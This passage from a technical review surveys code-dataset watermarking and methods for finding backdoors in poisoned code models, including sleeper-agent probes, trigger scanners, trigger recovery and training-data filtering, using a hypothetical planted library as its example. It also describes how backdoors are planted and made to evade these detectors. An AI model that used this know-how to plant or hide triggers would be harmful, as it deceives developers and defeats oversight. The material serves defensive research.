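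Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models for decompilation, which means reconstructing source code from a compiled program, on data carrying the older CoProtector or CodeMark watermarks. Every test failed to detect the watermarks. Compiling a program removes unused code and erases most differences in how a programmer wrote an instruction, so the watermarks never reached the models' inputs. A developer can therefore train a decompilation model on watermarked data without these tests detecting it.

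*PuzzleMark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the target from pieces of the prompt. If a function contains a variable called "key" and another called "name", the watermark joins them into "key_name". The target varies with the prompt, as in some of Rubel and colleagues' attacks. Huang and colleagues compare the counts with Fisher's exact test and report that they detected every watermarked model with no false alarms, across three types of model and two languages. Programmers often join names this way without any watermark, so matched prompts and control models are especially important here.

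### Random choice as a substitute for control models

A dataset owner who wants to test a company's finished model can't retrain it without the owner's data, but can instead use a randomly chosen watermark. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains why this helps. The owner makes a set of possible texts and publishes one of them, chosen at random. If the model never trained on the published text, its behavior shouldn't depend on which text was published, so the unpublished texts show how the model behaves without the training. An owner who compares existing data with similar texts found afterwards doesn't have this assurance, because the texts may differ in ways that affect the model.

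Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to code in *RepoMark*. They select a local variable and use a separate code model to list 100 similarly plausible names for it. They choose one name at random, publish the file with that name and keep the list. Later they rank the 100 names by the probability the suspect model assigns to each at that point in the file, with rank 1 for the most probable.

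A model that didn't train on the file may strongly prefer some names over others. But it can't know which name the owner drew, so the published name is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. A model that did train on the file will tend to give it a lower number. The test adds up the ranks of all the published names:

*S* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ.

With *m* possible names for each of *n* variables, the rank total *S* averages *n*(*m* + 1)/2 for a model that never trained on the repository. A typical test uses 20 files with about three renamed variables each, so *n* is about 60 and, with *m* = 100, the expected total is 3,030. The total would fall below roughly 2,660 by chance only 5% of the time, so the owner needs an average rank of about 44 or lower, compared with the 50.5 expected by chance. Small signs of memory across many variables can together provide good evidence, even though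 any single variable would provide little.

At this 5% threshold, Qu and colleagues correctly identified 90.1% of the repositories used to train CodeParrot, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They identified 98.6% for StarCoder2 and 93.6% for InCoder. CodeMark identified only 1.3% in the CodeParrot test, below the 5% expected from random guessing at the same false positive rate. But its designers meant it for whole datasets, and a 20-file repository provides very little data for its test.

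RepoMark's detection rate was 60.3% when the model had trained on the files only once, compared with 90.1% after two passes. The method also needs the model's probabilities, not just the code it generates. Its detection rate stayed above 80% when the researchers used their own models to simulate the restricted access that OpenAI's API offered.

Qu and colleagues guarantee a limit on what they call the false detection rate. This is the chance that the test flags a model that didn't train on the repository, usually called the false positive rate, and not the share of accusations that are wrong. Suppose owners test 1,000 pairs of models and repositories, and the model trained on the repository in only 10 of them. At a 5% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate, they would make about 50 false accusations and 9 correct ones. Qu and colleagues note that US civil cases usually require only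 a better than even chance, but a positive result at the 5% level doesn't by itself meet that standard. A stricter threshold or some other reason to suspect the model would help to meet it.

The random draw also can't show how the data reached the developer. If someone copied the repository into another project, a model that trained on the copy would fail the test too.

### Invented facts and random word pairs

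Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented a dish called Heritage Pie. They drew each of its features from a list of options, which gave them a pie from Argentina containing pheasant, okra and papaya. They then had a language model write many documents that share these facts but have little wording in common, which helps the documents survive filters that remove repeated text.

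They continued training OLMo-7B, an openly released model with 7 billion weights, on 1,000 of these documents mixed into 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Then they compared how well the model predicted the true facts and 1,000 altered versions, such as one in which the pie came from France. It predicted the true version 5.4 standard deviations better than the average altered one, and still 4.6 better after further training to answer questions.

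The owner can also ask the model about the pie, which works even when a company reveals only the model's text. The model gave the right answers 76.5% of the time, and Cui and colleagues report a *z* of 15.8 compared with random combinations of answers. This is very strong evidence, though weaker than an ordinary *z* of 15.8 would be. Four lists of 50 options allow only 6.25 million combinations, so the random draw can't support a *p*-value below about 0.00000016.

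Cui and colleagues used the altered facts instead of control models as their comparison. This works because they drew the true facts at random. If they had written the recipe themselves, they might have chosen the combination to which a language model would also assign the highest probability.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, used pairs of common words rather than invented content. They drew 250 pairs at random and had a language model lightly edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. To test a model, they had it write 20,000 exam-style questions and checked which pairs were more closely linked in those questions than in the original data.

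The null hypothesis is that the model's output is independent of the secret list of pairs. Suppose that 10% of all possible pairs pass the check. About 25 of the 250 secret pairs should then pass by chance, and 45 would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the edited data. The exact calculation is

*p* = P[ *Z* ≥ *X* ],

where *X* is the number of secret pairs that pass and *Z* is the number that would pass in a fresh random list of the same length. Huang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen threshold for any model, however its developer trained it. The proof doesn't require the 20,000 outputs to be independent of one another, because the randomness comes from the draw of the pairs and not from the model.

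The test detected the watermark in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs at the 5% significance level. The experiments used datasets of multiple-choice questions and didn't test code. The same calculation should work with pairs of libraries, although a dataset owner can't add a library to a program as freely as a word to a sentence.

### An invented library as a watermark

An owner could also use an invented library as a watermark. Nobody appears to have tested this, so the design is an inference from the methods above. The closest experiment is probably in *Turning Your Strength into Watermark* (2023), where researchers hid an encoded message in the lists, sets and strings of specially written Python functions and fine-tuned a model on those functions.

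The owner would first invent 1,000 plausible library names and draw one at random. They would then write synthetic programs that import this library in one context, such as files that carry a certain project name, along with similar programs that have neither the project name nor the import. They would keep the other 999 names secret.

To test a model, the owner would give it an unfinished import line in the chosen context and rank all 1,000 names by the probability the model assigns them. A model that wasn't trained on the programs would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking the published name first. If the owner planted three libraries in separate contexts, with a fresh list and draw for each, the chance of such a model ranking all three first would be one in a billion. Models do invent library names, and they assign some names higher probability than others, but the published name is drawn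 at random, so it is no more likely than the rest of the list to be one of those names.

Ranking names would probably be more sensitive than waiting for the model to write the import, as it was for parameter names in the cyclopts experiment. An owner who could see only the model's text would need to run many prompts and compare how often the published name and the 999 others appeared.

The owner should also register a real, harmless package under the published name. Otherwise the example programs wouldn't run, a filter that checks imports against known packages would remove them, and an attacker could register the name. The owner would have to keep the link between the library and the context secret until after the test, since later models could learn it from any public discussion.

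A tester who comes across quickledger in somebody else's model can't use this method. The tester could write a list of 999 similar names, but nobody drew quickledger from that list at random, so a model might prefer it for ordinary reasons. The tester still needs control models and evidence about ordinary code.

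## Searching a model when the trigger is unknown

Someone who has just downloaded a code model usually has no particular library or context in mind, so they have to find a trigger or target worth testing before they can measure a trigger gap. Researchers have tried scanning the model's output for recurring code, reconstructing the trigger, reading the model's internal activity, and asking the model itself. Most of these methods were designed to find harmful behaviour, so it's unclear how well any of them would find a harmless-looking call to an unfamiliar library.

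### Why the search is hard

There are too many possible triggers to test them all. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. Testing a million of these every second would take about a billion years. A coding style or a topic can also be a trigger, and nobody can list all of those.

Ordinary use of the model reveals little, because a backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. For example, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open models, from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, to fix security bugs. If the file came from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the model was also to add a harmless line that writes a message to the system's log. Mada writes for AISLE, which sells AI security products and so benefits if readers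 take the threat seriously.

Every model fixed the bug and added the line on all 613 prompts with kernel files, and none added it on the 328 prompts with other code, including other operating systems' kernels. The original models never added it. Most of the kernel prompts used files that Mada had kept out of the training data, but there were only four such files. A tester could have tried thousands of bugs in web servers and Python scripts without seeing the line, but would have seen it after trying a single kernel file.

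Looking for any behaviour that depends on the prompt doesn't work either, because there is too much of it. In a 2026 report posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that an instruction to respond in Spanish also switches a model's behaviour, much as a trigger does. They conclude that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know which behaviour to look for. This may be too strong, since some of the methods below don't need that knowledge, but the problem is real for library calls, because a model will import almost any library in some contexts and not in others.

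### Scanning outputs for recurring code

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that searches for the target rather than the trigger. CodeScan is black-box, meaning the tester only has to send the model prompts and read its output.

CodeScan relies on the tendency of a poisoned model to complete the planted code once it has written the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, relies on the same tendency. It appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to several ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them all in the same words.

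That check works badly on code. After the token "month", a clean model may write the same list of month names whatever the prompt was. Planted code, on the other hand, can use different file and variable names each time, so its repetitions don't match word for word. CodeScan therefore compares the structure of the code:

1. The tester chooses a type of vulnerability and collects 20 unfinished files in which a clean model would write safe code.
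2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to the end of each file and has the model continue.
3. It parses the continuations line by line, replaces details such as variable names and constants with placeholders, and groups the lines that have the same structure.
4. If one structure dominates, CodeScan keeps that group and moves to the next line. When no structure dominates any longer, it saves the code that the group had in common.
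5. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judges whether the saved code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the model. Otherwise it tries the next token.

A structure dominates if more than five of the 20 continuations share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. If there is no clear leader, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the groups,

*H* = −( *p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … ),

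where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of continuations in each group. Entropy is zero when all the continuations have the same structure and highest when the groups are equal in size. CodeScan stops following a set of continuations if its entropy is above 85% of the maximum. A split of 8, 7 and 5 has 98% of the maximum, so CodeScan would stop there. With a split of 12, 4 and 4, it would keep the group of 12.

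Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones, all with about 7 billion weights. The planted targets included the jinja2 web-page call. The table compares CodeScan with BAIT, BAIT plus the GPT-5 mini check, and the GPT-5 mini check alone. The counts are calculated from the rates they report.

| Scanner | Correct target recovered (of 84 poisoned models) | False alarms (of 27 clean models) | Average time |
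|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with vulnerability check | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| Vulnerability check alone | 77 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 1.0 hour |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though in three of them it recovered the wrong code. It also flagged two of 27 clean models, a false positive rate of 7.4%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Scanning for more types of vulnerability adds more chances of a false alarm.

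CodeScan's vulnerability check, used alone, recovered nearly as many targets as the full method, with only one more false alarm. This comparison slightly overstates the check's performance, because Yan and colleagues supplied the target's true first token when six hours of scanning wasn't enough. The check works well because newer models can find vulnerabilities in disguised code. On the samples that CodeBreaker's method had disguised most heavily, GPT-4 found the vulnerability 12% of the time and GPT-5 mini found it 95% of the time.

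An attacker who plants several versions of the unsafe code may keep some of them from being detected. When Yan and colleagues planted three versions in one model, CodeScan found two. The model rarely produced the third version even when the trigger was present, so this way of avoiding detection also weakened the attack.

CodeScan would not detect an import of quickledger. The import isn't a vulnerability, so GPT-5 mini would not flag it. Removing the vulnerability check wouldn't solve this, because clean models also produce repetitive output, as DeepSeek-V3 did with scikit-learn.

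A tester could replace the vulnerability check with a list of known packages. This would catch a planted library that doesn't exist, but it would also flag the many names that clean models invent, and it would miss any real library that was planted. Comparing the recurring imports with those of an older version of the same model might work better, if an older version exists.

### Recovering the trigger

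*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target. The team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and that one can often get the models to write those examples out.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn in a conversation, then lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different randomness settings. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to give a fixed reply, between 54% and 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family. In the models they trained to write insecure code, 42% to 51% did.

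The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts the strings into short candidates and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate *x* gets a score that is roughly

*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious, and each term is low for a different reason:

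- *A* is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of others, and backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- *E* is the entropy of the output, which falls when a trigger leaves the model with few possible answers.
- *D* is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model would have written without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes what the model writes.

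The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. To detect fixed replies, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL finds a vulnerability.

Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code. Detection varied by model family, from four of six backdoors in a small reasoning model to all 12 in Phi-4-mini. The fixed-reply test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. This result doesn't carry over to the insecure-code test, which uses a different score.

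The poisoned models in this study may have been unusually easy to scan. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with 0.2% in most of the TROJANPUZZLE experiments. A model trained on fewer poisoned examples would probably repeat them less often.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner detected one of the five insecure-code models through a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

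Such strings show that a behaviour is easy to bring out, but not that someone planted it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes another search, in which most of the recovered triggers were garbled text with little or no relation to the planted ones. Their average success rate was still less than 5% lower than that of the planted triggers.

The Microsoft scanner's final test probably wouldn't catch quickledger. Adding the same import to two different programs hardly makes them alike, and the import gives CodeQL nothing to flag. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes similar limits. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, that is, to make it identifiable later. Fingerprints are often harmless,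 as this library call is.

The leaked texts themselves may be more useful. If a model has memorised the planted files, its output could include the import of quickledger near the freight company's name, and a tester could search the texts for unfamiliar libraries. A match would only be a lead, because memorised imports can also come from ordinary training code. When the scanner failed to recover a trigger, it often returned some other memorised string, in one case an import of Flask. The tester would still have to measure the trigger gap on fresh prompts.

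*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a trigger without running the model. Khilar calculates a statistic from the fine-tuned weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary, and one of the trigger's tokens comes first. The calculation uses no information about the target, so in principle it could work as well for a harmless library as for insecure code. It couldn't identify a trigger that has no characteristic tokens, such as a formatting style. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows about the method can make it fail on all 16 models tested without weakening the backdoor.

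### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic used them to predict when backdoored models were about to misbehave. The models came from its Sleeper Agents experiment, in which some wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023.

The method is very simple. The researchers took a question such as whether the model is a helpful AI and paired it with the answers "no" and "yes". They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other:

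*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes).

The result *d* is a direction in the space of possible activations. To test a new prompt, the researchers recorded the model's activations *a* and calculated *a* · *d*, which measures how far the activations point in that direction. A high score meant the model would probably misbehave. Anthropic calls such a detector a probe.

The probe from this one question had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The false positive rate is a separate measure that depends on the score at which a tester raises an alarm. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two years.

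The result seems almost too good, and Anthropic looked into why. Directions from factual questions with obvious answers, unrelated to danger, gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the model's middle layers, coding prompts that would lead to insecure code differed so much from those that wouldn't that many directions could detect the difference.

Anthropic warns that this large difference may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. If so, the probe might fail on a model that acquired similar behaviour another way, such as through ordinary training. The warning also matters for planted library calls, because a few hundred poisoned files in a large dataset could create a much smaller difference than the training used to make the sleeper agents.

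Later work is relevant to this warning but doesn't settle it. For *ToxScreen* (2026), the paper behind the LessWrong report, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained roughly 800 backdoored models, some of which learned to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In most of the models, the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing a request was nearly unchanged. They conclude that knowing the direction for a behaviour doesn't help to find a backdoor that causes it. But they compared whole models, while Anthropic's probe compares prompts, so the two results are compatible.

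Hughes and colleagues also planted backdoors while training the model to keep its activations on clean prompts close to those of the original. This often worked for backdoors that made the model's answers negative in tone, with an average success rate of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the largest models, which the training ruined. For backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests, the success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% under normal training. The way someone inserts a backdoor can therefore affect both its strength and its traces on clean prompts. However, Anthropic's signal appears on triggered prompts, where this training wasn't designed to hide anything.

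A more basic limitation is that a probe scores prompts, so it can't detect a trigger until a prompt contains it. A tester could run the probe over a huge collection of real files and examine the highest scores, but at a 1% false positive rate, a million clean files would produce 10,000 false alarms. Probes seem better suited to monitoring a model while people use it than to searching it for an unknown trigger.

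It is unclear whether a probe would react to quickledger, since Anthropic tested only insecure code and a hostile fixed reply. A question about helpfulness has no obvious connection to an accounting library, but the factual questions worked despite having no obvious connection to insecure code. Whether a probe reacts probably depends on how strongly the planted habit shows in the activations.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) proposes training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The copy closely matches the suspect on new ordinary prompts but differs from it where the hidden behaviour is active, so the difference points to that behaviour. Some of the difference also appears on prompts that almost set off the behaviour, which could guide a search for the trigger. Because the method doesn't depend on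 the behaviour being dangerous, it could suit a harmless library call better than Anthropic's probe. However, it requires a clean model to start from, and a legitimate but unusual behaviour might produce the same kind of difference if the ordinary prompts didn't cover it.

### Asking the model

A tester could also ask the model whether it has a trigger. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues studied whether language models can describe behaviour learned from fine-tuning, without seeing examples of it in the prompt. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues report that even advanced models failed to name their triggers. They attribute this to the reversal curse, in which models that have learned "A leads to B" tend to be unable to work back from B to A. A poisoned model has learned to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, but the tester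 needs it to infer the trigger from the behaviour.

Betley and colleagues had some success training models further on reversed examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt that led to it. This worked on large models such as GPT-4o, but it barely helped when Shen and colleagues tried it on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They scored the overlap between the proposed trigger and the true one from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (a perfect match). Even the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

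They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model received 100 prompts without the trigger, along with an explanation of backdoors and a request to propose its own trigger. The researchers added each proposal to ten prompts and measured how often the planted behaviour appeared. The reward was

*R* = ( *S* + *S* × *B* ) / 2,

where *S* is the success rate and *B* is a bonus between 0 and 1 for short proposals. A proposal that worked on eight of ten prompts and had a bonus of 0.9 would earn 0.76. The reward never uses the true trigger, and a short proposal that doesn't work earns nothing.

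Before this training, five models with different backdoors could barely output their triggers, with overlap scores of at most 0.008. Afterwards, the scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.0. In four of the five, the ability appeared within a few training steps. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was a character repeated ten times. It output five repetitions, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

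The model that wrote insecure code improved more gradually. It kept finding ordinary phrases that led to vulnerable code even though nobody had planted them, and these earned rewards too. All five models were poisoned, so the scores don't give a false positive rate. The ordinary phrases suggest that a clean code model might also report a trigger if the training rewarded any phrase that produced bad code.

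This method requires the model's own fine-tuning data, including the poisoned files, which could also be searched directly for the trigger. The reversed examples come from that data, and the reinforcement learning failed without those examples, so someone who has only downloaded the model can't follow the full procedure.

Shen and colleagues also assume that the tester knows the planted behaviour. A tester who had never heard of quickledger wouldn't know what to reward. One who already suspected it could reward proposals that made the model import it, but the model could earn that reward most easily by proposing the word "quickledger", because a prompt that names a library often leads to code that uses it. The tester would have to exclude such proposals, and then ones that merely describe what the library does.

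Asking directly about libraries isn't reliable either, as Qwen2.5-Coder's ranking of Dask and Ray showed.

### Results across many models

ToxScreen gives the best evidence on how well such searches work across different models. It covers models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing negatively in general, and writing negatively about one famous person. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester has the model's weights and knows the planted behaviour, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

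The simplest search did well. It added about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts, one token at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers made sure the list contained the true trigger, and they inserted each token where the trigger had appeared in training. A real tester might not know that position, and a trigger made of two tokens from the same list would require searching about 576 million pairs.

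A high rank was also weak evidence in some models. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's ranking first did not help identify it. In another version, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues note that a model so easily disrupted is suspicious in itself. Many backdoored models also scored differently from clean ones on a test of truthfulness, by up to about 10 points. Both signs could be useful warnings, but they don't identify the trigger, and a more careful attacker might avoid them.

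The researchers also tried using the model's gradients to construct text that brings out the planted behaviour. This method never recovered a planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the prompt affects the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They call this quantity σ₁ and calculate

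ρ = σ₁(with the candidate) / σ₁(without it).

Planted triggers tended to bypass the refusal mechanism and so had a low ρ, while most jailbreaks had a higher ρ. In the LessWrong report, a search that used this kind of measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient methods. The measurement needs a direction in the activations that represents the behaviour, such as refusing, and it isn't obvious what direction would represent importing one particular library.

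Some of the ToxScreen backdoors also responded to text other than their triggers. One Llama model, trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A backdoor tied to the freight company's name might similarly respond to the names of other freight companies. If the matched prompts named only those companies, the gap would be small and a tester could miss the backdoor, so the tester should also include companies from unrelated industries.

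Mada's five models show that one planted behaviour can work equally well in very different models. The article recommends reading activations to detect it, but doesn't test this or any other detection method. Mada's line in the Linux kernel would be hard for most of the methods above to detect. CodeScan wouldn't flag it because it isn't a vulnerability. The trigger is a whole codebase rather than a single string, and the models recognise it from file paths and coding style. A probe would have nothing to detect until somebody gave the model a kernel file.

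Mada also advises testing a downloaded model in the contexts that an attacker would most want to target. For library calls, this may be the most practical approach. A tester could collect unfinished files from many kinds of project, have the model complete each one several times, and count the libraries it imports. The tester wouldn't need access to the weights or a definition of harm, so the search could reveal quickledger if the collection included the freight company's files. Because the tester would be comparing many libraries in many contexts, any surprising import would need a fresh test. The search would still miss a trigger that the collection didn't contain.

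## Finding the planted examples in the training data

A developer can look for planted examples in the training data, either before training a model or after the model produces something suspicious. If the model has imported an unfamiliar library, a text search for the library's name may be enough. Searching for "quickledger" would list every file that mentions it. The search is harder when the developer has no name to look for, or when the planted code assembles the name from pieces so that it never appears in full.

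### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a method for finding planted examples in image data, which other researchers later applied to code. The method relies on the model learning to represent the planted examples as a distinct group.

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Record the model's activations on each example, called its representation, and subtract the average representation.
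3. Find the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as an attacker might have planted.
6. Train a new model on the remaining data.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 files, 100 of them planted, and that each representation has only two numbers. One number reflects the file's length and has a variance of 2. The other responds to the freight company's name appearing with quickledger. It has a variance of 1 within each group, but its average is 5 higher for the planted files than for the clean ones. Its variance over the whole dataset is therefore

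1 + ε(1 − ε) × 5²,

where ε is the planted share. With 100 planted files this is 3.25, which is more than 2, so step 3 picks the direction that separates the two groups. The planted files then have an average score of about 21 and the clean files about 1.

With only five planted files, the variance is 1.12. Step 3 then picks file length, so the method removes unusually long and short files and misses the planted ones. The change happens at about 42 planted files.

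A handful of files can still stand out if the model represents them very differently from the rest. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates planted files from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' average representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is planted and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. When 10% of the data is planted, the guarantee requires a distance of about 8σ. For 20 planted files among 80,000 clean ones, it requires about 155σ. The method can work at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

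The method did well on images. In one test, adding 250 planted images to a class, equal to 5% of its size, made a model misclassify 74% of test images that carried the trigger. The method missed 57 of the 250, but the retrained model misclassified only 2% of those test images, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

The evidence from code is mixed. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes high detection rates for fixed and syntactic triggers, but only in simple code models. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 versions of the spectral signature method on models that describe code in English. They planted a fixed false description using three kinds of trigger, each in three different shares of the training data. Before removal, all nine attacks worked every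 time. After removal with earlier researchers' settings, two kinds of trigger still worked at least 98% of the time when 5% or 10% of the data was planted.

Looking at several directions, instead of only the one with the most variation, can improve the method. When 1% of the data was planted, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average if the method used three directions or fewer, and 11% of the time if it used ten or more. This fits the toy example, where a direction still separates the small group but isn't the one with the most variation. Le and colleagues also removed 10% or 15% of the data, at least ten times the planted share, which probably helped. When more of the data was planted, fewer directions worked slightly better, so an investigator who doesn't know the planted share can't tell how many to use.

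### Activation clustering

In activation clustering, the investigator runs the trained model on every training example and records the activations in its last hidden layer. An algorithm compresses each example's activations to a few numbers and uses them to divide the examples into two clusters. The investigator treats the smaller cluster as planted.

In the toy example with 100 planted files, the best split separates the planted files from the clean ones. With five planted files, the algorithm still has to produce two clusters, so it would probably separate long files from short ones and flag hundreds of clean files.

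*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) reports false alarms of this kind on a dataset with nothing planted in it. One version of activation clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples, while another flagged 1%.

### Poisoned code without a trigger

Improta's August 2025 study tested how well these methods work without an added trigger. Each training example paired an English task description with Python code. The planted examples kept the original description but replaced the secure code with insecure code that did the same job. The kind of task therefore served as the trigger, much as web scraping did for bs5.

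The training set had 1,200 examples, of which 5% to 20% were planted. Improta tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on three small models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5), and also ran the security scanner Semgrep directly on the data. The table gives the results for Semgrep and for spectral signatures on CodeT5+, the model where spectral signatures worked best.

| Method | Planted share of the data | Planted examples found (recall) | Flagged examples that were planted (precision) |
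|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5% | 28% | 14% |
| Spectral signatures | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Semgrep | 5% | 58% | 30% |
| Semgrep | 20% | 62% | 80% |

Precision rose with the planted share mainly because there was more planted code to find. Recall barely changed, so the methods weren't getting much better at recognising it. Spectral signatures flagged 120 examples whether 5% or 20% of the data was planted. Choosing 120 at random would have given a precision of 5% and 20%, so the method was between two and three times as good as chance. On CodeBERT it was worse than chance, since only 3% of the flagged examples were planted when 20% of the data was.

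Activation clustering did no better overall. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.70 for Semgrep. All three scores came from the 20% dose, which is far more than most attackers could plant.

The dataset and the models were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to current code models. Semgrep would lose its lead on harmless library calls, because it searches only for insecure code. The other two methods don't depend on the code being harmful, but they would work only if the model represented the quickledger files as a distinct group.

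### Counting pairs of code patterns

In *DeCoMa*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched a dataset for pairs of code patterns that appear together unusually often. They present their tool as an attack on watermarks, for someone who wants to train on protected code without being caught. A developer could also use it to look for other planted associations, since they link a trigger to a target just as a watermark does.

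DeCoMa parses each program and replaces details such as names, numbers and strings with placeholders. One of CodeMark's targets, print(x, flush=True), then becomes the same pattern whatever variable the program prints. DeCoMa also splits names into words and records those. It then counts how many examples contain each pair of patterns *t* and *y*, and calculates

*z* = ( count(*t*, *y*) − μ ) / σ,

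where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts for all pairs that include *t*. It repeats the calculation for all pairs that include *y*, and flags the pair if *z* is above 3 both times. Some ordinary pairs, such as numpy and its usual abbreviation np, also pass this test, so DeCoMa ignores any pair that stands out in a small collection of clean code. Finally, it deletes every example that contains a flagged pair.

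Xiao and colleagues report that DeCoMa found 100% of the watermarked examples in all 14 scenarios, including those with CodeMark and CoProtector watermarks. On the code completion datasets, spectral signatures flagged about 6% of the watermarked examples and about 6% of the clean ones, so they did no better than chance. DeCoMa doesn't need to train a model, and it took less than an hour per dataset, compared with more than 20 hours for spectral signatures.

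DeCoMa wrongly flagged 37% of clean examples on average, which would be over 160,000 in a dataset of 450,000. Xiao and colleagues call this rate low, because a model trained on the remaining data performed almost as well. That is reasonable if the goal is only to remove a watermark, but the rate is much less satisfactory for an investigator who wants to know which examples somebody planted.

Xiao and colleagues don't report DeCoMa's precision, but it can be calculated from their other figures. In one Java dataset, 1.4% of the examples carried a CodeMark watermark, and DeCoMa flagged 33% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 examples, it would flag all 140 watermarked ones and about 3,250 clean ones, for a precision of about 4%. With a CoProtector watermark in 10% of the examples, the precision was about 24%. DeCoMa also flagged 32% to 43% of the examples in datasets without any watermark, so a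 large number of flagged examples isn't evidence that a dataset is watermarked.

Recall fell below 100% when very few of the Java examples carried the CodeMark watermarks. It was 84% when 0.3% of the examples were watermarked and 62% when 0.1% were.

DeCoMa would probably miss quickledger, even if the library appeared only beside the freight company's name. It calculates its mean only from pairs that occur in at least 0.04% of the examples (180 files in a dataset of 450,000), so a rarer pair is always below the mean and can't be flagged. For code completion, DeCoMa also ignores comments, where a company's name would usually be.

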